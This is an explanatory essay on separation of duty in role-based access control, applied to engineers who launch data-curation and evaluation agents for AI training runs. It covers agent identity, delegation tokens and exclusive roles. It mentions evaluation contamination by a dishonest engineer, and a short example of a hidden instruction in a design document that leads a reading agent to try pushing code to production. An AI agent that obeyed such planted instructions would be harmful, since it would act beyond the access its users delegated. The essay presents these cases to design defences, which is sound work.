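# Static and dynamic separation of duty for people who launch AI agents

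## The problem of one engineer launching both the data and the evaluation agents

Separation of duty is the principle that a sensitive task should require at least two people. Access-control software can support it by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that no one person may combine them. At a company that develops AI, one engineer can launch an agent that curates the data for training a model and another agent that evaluates the finished model. That engineer then shapes both what the model learns and how the company judges it, possibly without any colleague taking part in either step.

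Can the company bar one engineer from launching both the data agent and the evaluation agent for the same training run? A training run is one process of training a particular model, with its own data, code and checkpoints (saved states of the model). A launch is a person's act of starting an agent in a given role for a given training run. The rule would apply to the person who launches the agents and would not cover how the agents behave once they are running.

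### What the two agents do

A data-curation agent selects, filters, writes or labels the data that a model trains on. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples for teaching a model to handle images and text together, and limited the training set to 10,000. Over ten rounds, each agent looked through the pool, wrote a script that picked or mixed examples, submitted the result for training, read the scores and revised the script. The best of the four agents, Claude Code, raised the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.8 to 33.7. Training on the whole pool gave 37.1, so the agent achieved 59% of that gain with about 1.5% of the data. The best of ten random selections reached 32.5, so much of the gain came from training on any examples from the pool, but the agent's choices also raised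 the score.

An evaluation agent designs, runs or scores the tests by which the company judges the trained model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a toolbox of this kind, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model, the auditor, simulates scenarios for the new model. Another, the judge, scores the transcripts for misaligned behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people inside and outside the industry will see the results as neutral. At least one developer therefore sees value in some distance between the maker of a model and the maker of its tests, although the handover does not determine who starts the tests for a particular model.

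One engineer launching both agents can cause problems even without bad intent. If the engineer believes that a model's main weakness is arithmetic, they will probably ask one agent for arithmetic data and the other for arithmetic tests, the scores will go up, and a weakness elsewhere will go unnoticed. A dishonest engineer could do more harm, for instance by having test questions added to the training data.

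Kang and colleagues guarded against that last trick with an automatic audit that compared every submitted dataset with the test questions and answers before training began. The agent could not alter the audit, the training recipe or the evaluation code. These controls restrict the agent, but they would not restrict a person with authority over both the data and the tests. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) does not separate data selection from evaluation in its working loop. One launch starts a single agent that searches a public repository for data, fine-tunes a base model on what it keeps, scores the result on benchmarks and revises its principles for picking data before the next round.

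Both of those are research set-ups, but the conditions for the engineer's case also exist in industry. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor; before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents. Its breakdown of the agents' work has categories for building code and datasets and for running training and evaluation runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) likewise describes a company that is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. These sources don't show how often one person's agents handle both the data and the tests of one model, but it could happen without any unusual arrangement.

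### Where separation of duty comes from

The older name for the principle, in banking and the military, is the two-man rule. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces its first appearance in the computer security literature to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that lists eight design principles for protecting information. Saltzer and Schroeder call this one "separation of privilege" and credit Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that needs a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can keep the keys in different places and entrust each to a different person, organization or program, so that one "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is no longer enough to expose the protected information.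 Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

Separation of duty is meant to prevent accidents as well as fraud. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) states that neither fraud nor a major error should be possible unless several people deliberately collude. It adds that an organization can make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. The engineer's fixed idea about arithmetic is a source of error, and a colleague with different fixed ideas would provide some protection against it.

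A two-key lock needs two people for one act. Most office work consists of a series of acts over days or weeks, and Clark and Wilson (1987), writing about commercial security, applied the principle to work of that shape. In their example, which Li and colleagues retell, a company buys goods in four steps:

1. Someone orders the goods and records the details of the order.
2. Someone records the arrival of the invoice and checks it against the order.
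3. Someone verifies that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Someone authorizes payment to the supplier.

The company wants to avoid paying for an order that nobody placed, or for goods that differ from the order and the invoice. Li and colleagues think that requiring a different person at every step may be too strict. They suggest that at least three people carry out the four steps, and that nobody both orders goods and authorizes payment for them. The clerk who placed the order may still log the invoice.

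Clark and Wilson also explained why software alone cannot ensure that a company's records match the world. A computer normally has no sensors in the warehouse, so it cannot check the records against what is there. The company checks them indirectly, by dividing the operation into parts and having a different person carry out each part. Similarly, a log can prove that a trained model was evaluated and what it scored, but not that the test was fair. To establish that, someone other than the person who chose the data must take part in the testing.

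In the purchasing example, curation corresponds to placing the order and evaluation to approving the payment. The parallel is only a rough one, because an invoice either matches an order or doesn't, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a model is good enough.

Li and colleagues distinguish separation of duty from mutually exclusive roles, a distinction they find missing in some of the earlier literature. Separation of duty is the goal of requiring a certain number of people for a task, and mutually exclusive roles are a mechanism for reaching it. The mechanism can be in place while the goal goes unmet. For example, if an administrator has put every permission for a task into a single role, one person can still do the whole task even if that role is declared exclusive with another.

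### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The mechanism belongs to role-based access control (RBAC), in which permissions attach to roles and people get permissions by holding roles. RBAC is attractive mostly because it simplifies administration. When an employee moves to a new function, an administrator replaces the old role with the new one instead of revoking and granting permissions one at a time. NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* cites a European bank with more than 50,000 employees that ended up with about 1,300 roles.

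In their model, Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being and a role as a job function within an organization, with its associated authority and responsibility. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects, such as files, database tables or resources like processor time. For a launch, the operation would be starting an agent, and the objects would be whatever the agent needs to work on the run.

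User assignment is a set of pairs, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, and a person holds a role exactly when (person, role) is in the set. One person may hold many roles, and many people may hold the same role. Permission assignment is the corresponding set of pairs for permissions and roles.

Holding a role is different from using it, and RBAC captures the difference with sessions. A session is a period of use that belongs to one user, in which some of that user's roles are active. The user chooses which roles to activate, but only from among the roles in the user's assignment:

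session_roles(s) ⊆ { r : (session_users(s), r) ∈ UA }

Here session_users(s) is the person session s belongs to. A session's permissions are the union of the permissions of its active roles. A person may have several sessions open at once, and can then use the permissions of every role active in any of them.

Nothing so far stops one person from combining roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues require every RBAC system to let users exercise the permissions of several roles at the same time, which rules out products that allow only one active role. An organization that wants to keep two roles apart has to add a constraint. The model offers static separation of duty, which limits the roles a person may hold, and dynamic separation of duty, which limits the roles a person may have active at the same time.

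### The standard and its present status

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalized RBAC in a 1992 paper. In 2000, NIST proposed a unified model that combined their work with a framework that Ravi Sandhu and colleagues had published in 1996. Ferraiolo and colleagues revised the proposal after public comments and published the revision as a draft in 2001. The model went to INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, in October 2001. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the resulting standard, INCITS 359-2004, on February 3, 2004 (ANSI, *Information Technology*, 2004).

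INCITS republished the standard in 2012 and has since reaffirmed it, according to ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359*. ANSI's store lists INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), reaffirmed in 2022, as the most recent edition and shows no amendments or corrections. The definition of a role has kept its 2004 wording. NIST has archived the RBAC project that produced the standard and no longer supports that project.

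The 2004 RBAC standard is voluntary, and a product can conform to it by implementing only the core (users, roles, permissions and sessions). Static and dynamic separation of duty are both optional, so a company could buy a conforming system that has no way to declare two roles exclusive.

### Ana, Ben and five test cases

Suppose Ana and Ben are engineers at a company with two training runs under way, T-7 and T-8. The company has created two launch roles, each of which permits a human to start one kind of agent. A "curation launcher" may start data-curation agents, and an "evaluation launcher" may start evaluation agents. Neither role is specific to a run, so a curation launcher may start data-curation agents for both T-7 and T-8. Every launch is logged in a launch record, which lists the human, the agent, the agent's role, the training run and the time.

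Before the company adopts any rule, Ana and Ben each hold both roles, except in case E, where Ana starts as a curation launcher only.

- **(A)** Ana launches both agents for T-7 in one session.
- **(B)** Ana launches both agents for T-7 at the same time, in two sessions.
- **(C)** Ana launches one agent for T-7 after the other has finished.
- **(D)** Ana launches the data-curation agent for T-7 and the evaluation agent for T-8.
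- **(E)** Ana launches the data-curation agent for T-7, changes jobs, and then launches the evaluation agent for T-7.

Case C is probably the most common. A model has to exist before anyone can test it, so in a simple project curation ends before evaluation starts, perhaps weeks before. The overlap in cases A and B arises when the work is done in rounds, with new data following each set of scores, as it was for Kang and colleagues.

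In A, B, C and E the outcome is the same: Ana has launched both agents for T-7, which is exactly what the company wanted to prevent. Case D is there to catch a rule that forbids too much. No single run has Ana on both sides, and if the rule stops her anyway, the company has lost an evaluator for T-8 and gained little. (That assumes T-8 does not reuse the data from T-7. If it does, Ana would be testing a model partly built on her own selection, under a different run number.)

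Case E resembles an example from Li and colleagues, in which Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. While the order is still open, an administrator revokes that permission and gives Bob permission to authorize payments. Ana's move is just as ordinary. She gives up "curation launcher", receives "evaluation launcher", and finds that T-7 still has to be tested.

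## Whether the human or the agent counts as the user

Static and dynamic separation-of-duty constraints in RBAC both restrict users, so a rule meant for Ana works only if the software treats her as the user when it runs the check. It does when she types every command herself. If she starts an agent that opens the dataset, whether the software treats her as the user depends on how the company has set up the agent's identity.

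In their 2001 proposal, Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being. They say the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but leave those out for simplicity. Their formulas and definitions still work if a company puts agents into the set USERS, but the constraints may then restrict the agents instead of the people who start them.

### Three ways to identify an agent

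Suppose Ana launches a data-curation agent, cur-1, and an evaluation agent, eval-1, both for training run T-7. The work itself requires permissions: cur-1 has to change the training data, and eval-1 has to run tests and record scores. Say the company has collected these permissions into two roles, "data curator" and "evaluator", and has declared the two mutually exclusive. (The launch roles are something else, since they only permit a person to start an agent.)

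In the session model, the agents have no identity of their own and run as two sessions of Ana's:

session_users(s₁) = session_users(s₂) = Ana

A session can activate only its own user's roles, so Ana would have to use both roles to launch both agents. The exclusion therefore restricts her just as it would if she did the work by hand, and the company doesn't need a new mechanism to enforce it.

Many people already work this way, such as when they run a coding agent on a laptop under their own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns against it. An agent with a person's account can impersonate that person and has broad access, which undermines non-repudiation (the ability to prove later who did something). If test questions turn up in the training data for T-7, the log will show Ana's name whether she put them there, told the agent to, or knew nothing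 about it. The session model also gives a launcher more power than launching requires. eval-1 can record scores only if Ana has permission to record them, so she could enter them herself.

In the agent-as-user model, each agent has an account and a role of its own. The relevant part of the user assignment is

{ (cur-1, data curator), (eval-1, evaluator) } ⊆ UA

No user holds both roles and neither agent ever activates a second role, so the static and dynamic constraints are both satisfied. Even a check of each user's past actions would find no violation, because each agent has worked on only one side. Ana launched both agents, but the data that the software compares doesn't include her name. The software allows all five test cases, including the four that the company wanted to stop.

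The exclusion still has some use in this model. It would rule out a single agent like the one in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, which both picks the data and scores the result. It would also keep cur-1 from altering the scores if a malicious document in the data pool misled it. But an engineer who wants to control both tasks can get around the exclusion by launching a separate agent for each.

In the delegate model, each agent has its own identity, and a record links it to the human it acts for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a proposed internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes this arrangement from the session model. It deals with security tokens, which are sets of statements, usually signed, about who someone is and what they may do. If an agent impersonates Ana, it has her rights, and a service that receives its token can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its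 own identity, and the service can tell that it is acting for Ana. Neither impersonation nor delegation describes a party that acts on its own behalf, which is how the agent-as-user model treats an agent.

Delegation makes Ana's name available when the check runs, but someone still has to write a rule that uses it. If the exclusion keeps comparing the roles of cur-1 and eval-1, both agents pass as before.

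*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, sorts identities differently, into user-level, agent-level and task-level. User-level identity matches the session model, and agent-level identity gives each agent its own. A task-level identity lasts for only one task or session, and it may or may not be linked to a person. It would still help with record-keeping, because an agent identity that exists for a single launch can't belong to both Ana's launch and Ben's.

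### Putting the exclusion on the launch roles

The company can apply the constraint to Ana by requiring a permission to launch agents and including that permission in the launch roles. It declares "curation launcher" and "evaluation launcher" mutually exclusive and assigns them only to people. The users in the constraint are then human beings again, as they were in 2001, and the security team can give the agents whatever identities it prefers.

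A rule about launchers depends on this shift, because people can break an exclusion on launch roles without any agent breaking an exclusion on ag roles, and the reverse. When Ana launches cur-1 and eval-1, each agent keeps to one role, but Ana has used both launch roles. If instead Ana launches cur-1 as a data curator and Ben later launches it as an evaluator, neither person has used both launch roles, but the same agent has done both jobs, perhaps with notes from the first still in its memory. A company may well want both exclusions, but only the one on launch roles covers Ana's launching of both agents.

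A launch role can also be narrow, so Ana might have permission to start eval-1 but not to write a score. The session model doesn't allow this arrangement.

The software checks for the launch role when Ana requests a launch. If she makes the request herself, she is logged in as herself, so the software can look up her roles without a token from the agent. The agent may then work for days under its own identity. But the company needs a lasting link between Ana and the agent when a later decision depends on what she launched earlier, as in case C, or when an agent or a scheduled job requests the launch.

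### The launch relation

User assignment records what a person may do. To record what people have launched, the company needs a second relation:

LAUNCH ⊆ HUMANS × AGENTS × AGENT_ROLES × RUNS × TIMES

Each element of LAUNCH is one launch record. In case C, where Ana launches one agent after the other has finished, the relation might contain:

- (Ana, cur-1, data curator, T-7, May 4)
- (Ana, eval-1, evaluator, T-7, June 15)

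In case D, the second record would have T-8 instead of T-7, and only this entry distinguishes a harmless pair of launches from the pair the company wants to prevent. Core RBAC can't record that entry, because nothing in a session identifies a training run.

The agent and its role need separate entries because one doesn't determine the other. Kang and colleagues used ordinary coding agents for data curation, and the same software could be writing tests the next day. The agent's identifier lets an auditor match the launch with the agent's own logs. The time shows which launch came first and, if Ana changed jobs between launches, which roles she held at each.

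The first entry has to be a person. If the software copies the account that made the request, it may record a shared account or another agent, and the relation will be no more useful than the agent-as-user model. So the agent has to carry Ana's name in a form that other software can check.

### Tokens that carry the human's name

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular human, and that the human has granted it the necessary permissions. They build on OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for logging in, and its identity provider, the service that vouches for who someone is. For Ana it would go roughly as follows:

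1. Ana logs in, and the identity provider issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers cur-1 with the provider. The agent gets an ID token of its own, which can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorizes cur-1 to act for her. It refers to both ID tokens, for example by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token), and it has an expiry date or an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it.
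4. When cur-1 contacts a service, the service checks the signature, both ID tokens and the limits of the delegation.

Ana's own signature is better evidence than an entry that a server wrote about her. However, the token shows only that cur-1 may act for Ana until a certain date. It doesn't prove a launch, because cur-1 might start once, several times or never before then. It also doesn't name a training run unless the company adds one, although the format has room for the agent's goal and scope. South and colleagues suggest that registration could happen automatically in the background when a vendor creates an agent. If the signing became automatic too, the signature would be better evidence of what Ana's account did than of what Ana did herself.

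*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* has a more compact form. The subject of a token, "sub", is the party whose rights the agent is using, and the "act" claim (a claim is one statement inside a token) identifies the party now using them. A token for Ana's first agent would contain:

```
{ "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "cur-1" } }
```

If cur-1 passes part of the work to another agent, the new agent goes into the outer "act" and cur-1 moves one level deeper, so the token records the delegation history. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

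This does no harm as long as Ana is the subject, since "sub" stays at the top level however long the chain becomes. But if the chain starts from a team's service account and Ana appears only as an earlier actor, her name is in the token, and the standard does not allow a service to deny the launch because of it. A company that wants to apply a rule to launchers has to make the human the subject from the start. It also has to request delegation explicitly, because the standard makes the token that identifies the acting party optional. An exchange without that token produces impersonation, which brings back the session model.

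The "sub" field doesn't always identify a person, either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that deployments routinely use it for end users, service accounts, AI agents and other software, with no standard way to tell them apart. The draft proposes one additional claim to classify the subject and another to classify the actor. It also recommends that services check the subject and the current actor as a pair when the access is sensitive. With these claims, software could refuse any launch record whose first entry isn't a person. But the proposal is an individual's draft that expires on November 1, 2026, and it lets each organization decide who may act for whom.

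### Delegation as a stored relation

A token's contents are fixed after it is issued. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider this a poor fit for agents, which pass work to other agents and whose authority may need to change while they run. They instead keep delegations in a central graph. One edge links a person to an agent, another links the agent to a session, and a third places the session in a scope, such as a project. The software checks the current graph whenever an agent tries to act, so removing an edge takes effect at the next check.

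In one example, a developer, Alice, can view a project's folder and write to its code repository. She delegates this access to a planning agent until a set time. That agent delegates reading to one agent and repository work to another. The reading agent is allowed to open a design document because a chain of delegations connects it to Alice, who is allowed to open it. If the document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production, the reading agent may try to follow it, but the software denies the attempt because the agent has no delegation for the repository.

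Ibrahim and Li prove that this works in general. If an agent *a* has a permission on an object *o*, then there is a human *u* such that:

- *u* has the same permission on *o*,
- a chain of valid delegations runs from *u* to *a*, and
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

In the proof, agents and humans are separate types in the graph, so an agent can't get a permission by the route meant for humans. The only other route requires both a chain from a permitted human and a session in the right scope.

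The first condition matters most in Ana's case, because it means an agent can never do anything that at least one human behind it isn't permitted to do. If the company keeps Ana from holding the evaluator's permissions, then no agent with only Ana behind it can evaluate anything, so an ordinary exclusion on people's permissions extends to the agents they launch. As in the session model, the drawback is that whoever launches an evaluation agent must have permission to do the evaluation in person.

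The theorem guarantees that there is a human, but it doesn't identify who performed the launch. If Ana and Ben have both delegated to cur-1, either of them satisfies the theorem. The session doesn't identify the launcher either, because the published schema links a session to its agent but not to the person who started it. A company could fix this by creating a new agent identity for each launch or by adding the human to the session. If it also defined a scope for each training run, the graph would contain everything in a launch record except perhaps the time.

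Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Ibrahim and Li measured checks on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 stored relations, and the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average rose more than the median, reaching 2.2 times the average without agents in the largest case, because a minority of checks were slow. The slowdown might matter for a file system that answers thousands of requests, but nobody will notice it when launching an agent that then runs for hours.

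### What exists in late 2026

The parts of a solution exist, mostly as research. In their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang find that the protocols emerging as industry standards authenticate both ends of a connection but support only coarse permissions. These protocols include the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol. Research systems go further. AIP uses signed credentials to tie a delegation to a specific invocation, which is close to what a launch record needs. Bounded Agents keeps a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. This resembles separation of duty, but if Ana's two agents run in separate sessions, neither history contains a prohibited combination.

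In February 2026, NIST had not yet settled how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to do this and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human's authorization. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference talk. By August, NIST had reported agreement among companies and identity vendors that an agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system" that operates it. The words "or system" matter for a rule about launchers, because an agent bound to a scheduling system would meet that description without being tied to Ana.

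### Separate identities and the missing launcher

*AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that agents never use a human's credentials or roles. Instead, each type of agent gets its own service identity, with only the permissions its tasks require. This is sensible because an agent that inherits Ana's permissions can do anything she can, including things unrelated to T-7, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted.

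AWS also recommends an organization-wide policy that stops agents from taking on roles meant for human operators, which would help a company that restricts launchers. If the policy covers the launch roles, cur-1 can't make itself an evaluation launcher and start eval-1 as though it were a person.

But the same advice can remove Ana from the record. AWS distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, which carry the user's identity as claims in a token, from autonomous agents, which run under their service identity alone. A data-curation agent that works through a large pool overnight could easily be classed as autonomous. Its log entries would then attribute every action to the agent, which still meets the stated aim of attributing each action to either an agent or a human. Since the advice is to create one identity for each type of agent, Ana's curation agent and Ben's might even share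 one.

The company can fix this and keep separate identities by writing a launch record before the agent starts, or by setting up the agent to act on behalf of a user. AWS describes a custom way to do the second with Amazon Cognito, its login service. In that setup, the token has the agent as "sub" and the user in a claim called "onBehalfOf". *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* does the reverse, with the human as "sub" and the agent inside "act". Software that takes "sub" to be the launcher would get cur-1 from the Cognito token and Ana from the other, so a company that uses both has to convert them to one format before it compares launches.

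Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a similar division, with separate access-policy templates for agents without user context and for agents that act on someone's behalf. Entra can also record a sponsor for each agent, which Microsoft defines as the human user or group accountable for it. The sponsor field doesn't reliably identify the person who launched the agent, because the sponsor can be a group and can change. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the organization, and Microsoft has added a workflow that can transfer it when the sponsor changes roles.

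That makes sense for accountability, since somebody has to look after the agent, but in case E it would defeat the rule. Suppose Ana launches cur-1 for T-7 and then changes jobs, and a colleague becomes the sponsor of cur-1. When Ana later asks to launch eval-1 for T-7, the sponsor field no longer connects her with the data. The human in a launch record therefore has to stay the same even after that person changes jobs.

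## Static separation: barring a person from holding both launch roles

The bluntest way to stop Ana from launching both agents is to bar her from holding both launch roles. The RBAC standard calls this static separation of duty (SSD). SSD restricts which roles an administrator may assign, so it applies before Ana opens a session or launches anything.

### The definition

Ferraiolo and colleagues define an SSD constraint as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a whole number of at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from the set. In symbols:

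∀ (rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀ t ⊆ rs : |t| ≥ n ⇒ ⋂_{r ∈ t} assigned_users(r) = ∅

- SSD is the collection of all the constraints that the company has declared.
- t is any selection of roles from rs, and |t| is the number of roles in it.
- assigned_users(r) is the set of people who hold role r, that is, { u : (u, r) ∈ UA }.
- ⋂ is the intersection, here the people who hold every role in t, and ∅ is the empty set.

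So if someone picks any n or more roles from the set, there must be nobody who holds all of them.

For the launch rule, rs is {curation launcher, evaluation launcher} and n is 2. The only selection with at least two roles is the whole set, and the formula shrinks to:

assigned_users(curation launcher) ∩ assigned_users(evaluation launcher) = ∅

With only two roles, n has to be 2, so the choice of n matters only for larger sets. Suppose the company also has a "release approver", who decides whether a trained model goes to customers. Under the constraint ({curation launcher, evaluation launcher, release approver}, 3), a person may hold any two of the three roles but not all of them. Ana could then launch both agents for T-7, as long as somebody else approved the release. With n = 2 and the same three roles, she could hold only one.

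Earlier RBAC models allowed only exclusive pairs of roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought this too restrictive and gave the example of an organization that forbids anyone to hold three of the four roles in its purchasing function. In Ana's case, the company needs an exclusive pair. Once it has declared the two launch roles exclusive, the three-role constraint with n = 3 excludes no one else, because anyone who held all three roles would already hold both launch roles.

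### What happens when an administrator tries to give Ana the second role

Ana and Ben each hold both launch roles, so the company can't create the SSD constraint yet. The standard's command for creating one is valid only if the existing assignments satisfy it. The administrator must first remove one role from each of them. Suppose Ana stays a curation launcher and Ben stays an evaluation launcher.

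Some weeks later Ben goes on leave, and Ana's manager asks the administrator to make her an evaluation launcher as well. The standard's assignment command has four conditions:

1. Ana is a user in the system.
2. "Evaluation launcher" is an existing role.
3. Ana does not already hold it.
4. Every SSD constraint would still hold after the assignment.

Ana's request meets conditions 1 to 3. To test condition 4, the software provisionally adds her to the evaluation launchers, which gives {Ben, Ana}. It then intersects that set with the curation launchers, {Ana}. The result, {Ana}, isn't empty, so the command is invalid and the user assignment doesn't change.

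The main attraction of SSD is its simplicity. No further check takes place when Ana opens a session or launches an agent. SSD leaves the session functions of core RBAC unchanged, so the company needs no new software at the point of launch. An auditor can confirm the exclusion by comparing two lists of names and doesn't need launch records.

If an administrator takes a role away from Ana while it is active in an open session, ANSI's 2004 text allows the product to end the session, wait for it to finish or deactivate the role. Waiting is a poor choice for launch roles, because Ana might keep launching data-curation agents from the old session after she has become an evaluation launcher. Under any of these options, an agent that she has already launched under its own identity may keep running.

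### Roles that inherit other roles

Many companies arrange their roles in a hierarchy. A senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, and the people who hold the senior role count as members of the junior ones. Ferraiolo and colleagues call these people the authorized users of a role:

authorized_users(r) = { u : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some role r′ ≥ r }

Here r′ ≥ r means that r′ is r itself or a role that inherits r. In a system with a role hierarchy, the SSD formula differs only in using authorized_users instead of assigned_users. Without this change, an administrator could get around an exclusion by creating a role that inherits the excluded roles.

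Suppose the company has a "training lead" role that inherits both launch roles. Anyone who held it would be an authorized user of both, which the constraint forbids, so nobody can be a training lead. The constraint also applies when an administrator edits the hierarchy. If Carla is already a training lead and her role inherits only "curation launcher", the software has to reject an attempt to make it inherit "evaluation launcher" too.

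In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), Kuhn proved that two exclusive roles can never have a common senior role in his model. A system with even one exclusive pair therefore can't have a "root" role that inherits everything. One exclusive role also can't inherit the other. But the two can share a junior role, such as the basic "employee" role in a hospital, so both kinds of launcher can inherit the permissions the company gives to all engineers.

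Chen and Li (2006) argue in *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* that a hierarchy has no reason to include a role no one can hold. They call a constraint incompatible with a hierarchy if it leaves any role unusable, which happens exactly when n of the constraint's roles have a common senior. A company that finds such a conflict has to change the constraint or the hierarchy. For the launch rule it should probably change the hierarchy, since the rule is meant to prevent any one person, such as a training lead, from being able to launch both agents. Carla can still supervise both groups, because managing people doesn't require having their permissions.

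Sometimes the hierarchy is a good reason to choose a larger n. In one of Chen and Li's examples, there are three basic roles with one permission each, and three senior roles that each inherit a different pair of them. No one person should have all three permissions. Setting n = 2 doesn't work, because making any two basic roles exclusive would leave the senior role that inherits both without members. A constraint on all three basic roles with n = 3 meets the requirement and leaves every role usable. Chen and Li prove that the same thing happens at every larger n, so exclusive pairs can't always replace a constraint with a larger n.

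Implementing the standard's formula literally can let one person inherit both launch roles. Under the standard's text, an assignment is valid only if the SSD constraints are satisfied afterward, which covers inherited roles. But the formula printed below it adds the new user only to the assigned role, not to the roles it inherits. If the administrator makes Ana a training lead, a role that inherits both launch roles, the formula adds her to neither set of launchers, so their intersection stays empty and the assignment goes through.

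Ninghui Li, Ji-Won Byun and Elisa Bertino criticized other flaws in the standard in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control*, and its original proposers thanked them in *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007) for pointing out some technical errors. A buyer can check how a product behaves by trying to assign a test user to a role that inherits both launch roles.

### Exclusive roles do not guarantee separate people

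The company doesn't care about role names for their own sake. It wants no single person to be able to launch both agents. Li and colleagues write an objective of this kind as a set of permissions and a number k, the smallest number of people who may together have all of them:

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

The system state is safe if no k − 1 users together have every permission in the set. (The n here counts permissions and is unrelated to the n in an SSD constraint.) For the launch rule, the objective is ssod⟨{launch curation, launch evaluation}, 2⟩, which means no one person has both permissions. This objective doesn't mention roles, so a company could adopt it without using RBAC.

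An SSD constraint doesn't mention permissions. Whether it achieves the objective depends on which permissions each role has, so the company can satisfy one while violating the other. Suppose a "pipeline administrator" restarts crashed agents, and someone has given that role both launch permissions directly so that it can do this. Ana gives up "curation launcher" and becomes a pipeline administrator. She now satisfies the SSD constraint because she holds neither launch role, but she can launch both agents for T-7.

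"Pipeline administrator" gives its holder the same power as "training lead". The constraint blocks the training lead only because that role inherits its permissions from the launch roles.

Adding "pipeline administrator" to the exclusive set wouldn't help either, because Ana needs only that one role. Li and colleagues prove that if a single role has all the permissions for a two-person task and inherits no other role, no set of exclusions can enforce the two-person requirement. If the role does inherit another, an exclusion could help only by making the role impossible to hold.

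The gap can also arise from a combination of roles that look harmless. To adapt an abstract example from Kuhn, suppose launching an evaluation agent takes two permissions, one to start the agent and one to give it a run's checkpoints. A "test maintainer" can start evaluation agents to try out new tests, and a "model archivist" can share checkpoints. If Ana is a curation launcher and also holds these two roles, she can evaluate T-7 without becoming an evaluation launcher.

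Li and colleagues think the standard's terminology encourages this mistake by calling an exclusion between roles "separation of duty". They also warn that an exclusion may stop meeting its objective when someone changes the permissions. The standard doesn't prevent this, because its command for granting a permission requires only that the permission and the role exist, with no SSD check. An administrator could give the "curation launcher" role permission to launch evaluation agents, and the constraint would still be satisfied.

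Ferraiolo and colleagues deliberately left out constraints that also cover permissions and objects. They knew of research on such constraints, but in 2001 they saw no consensus on them and knew of no commercial product that implemented them.

### Kuhn's remedy

Kuhn's answer is complete exclusion, a rule that if a role is exclusive with another role, none of its permissions may belong to any other role. He proves that this rule, together with an exclusion that applies when administrators assign roles, is enough to keep one person from doing a whole task.

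The proof is short. Take a task whose permissions the company has divided between two exclusive roles. Under complete exclusion, each of these permissions belongs to only one role. Anyone who had all of them would therefore have to hold both roles, and the assignment check forbids that. (The division matters. If the company put both launch permissions into "curation launcher", each would still belong to only one role, but Ana could use both.)

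For the launch rule, this means removing both launch permissions from "pipeline administrator", along with any test maintainer and model archivist permissions that overlap with evaluation launching. Kuhn suggests putting sensitive permissions into their own roles, which other roles can inherit. The company could have one pipeline administrator role that inherits "curation launcher" and another that inherits "evaluation launcher", so that somebody can still restart crashed agents. The SSD constraint would cover both administrator roles because it counts inherited roles.

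Complete exclusion covers every permission in an exclusive role, including trivial ones. If "evaluation launcher" contained the permission to read the company's job logs, no other role could contain it. The two launch roles should therefore contain only launch permissions, and ordinary permissions should go in a junior role that both inherit.

Kuhn also considers a weaker rule, partial exclusion, under which each exclusive role needs only one permission that the other lacks. He shows that partial exclusion is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The pipeline administrator example satisfies this rule, since each launch role has a permission that the other doesn't.

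### How hard it is to check

Checking that everyone's roles satisfy a set of exclusions is easy. The software counts how many roles each user holds from each exclusive set and compares the count with n. When an administrator assigns one new role, the software only has to check the person who receives it.

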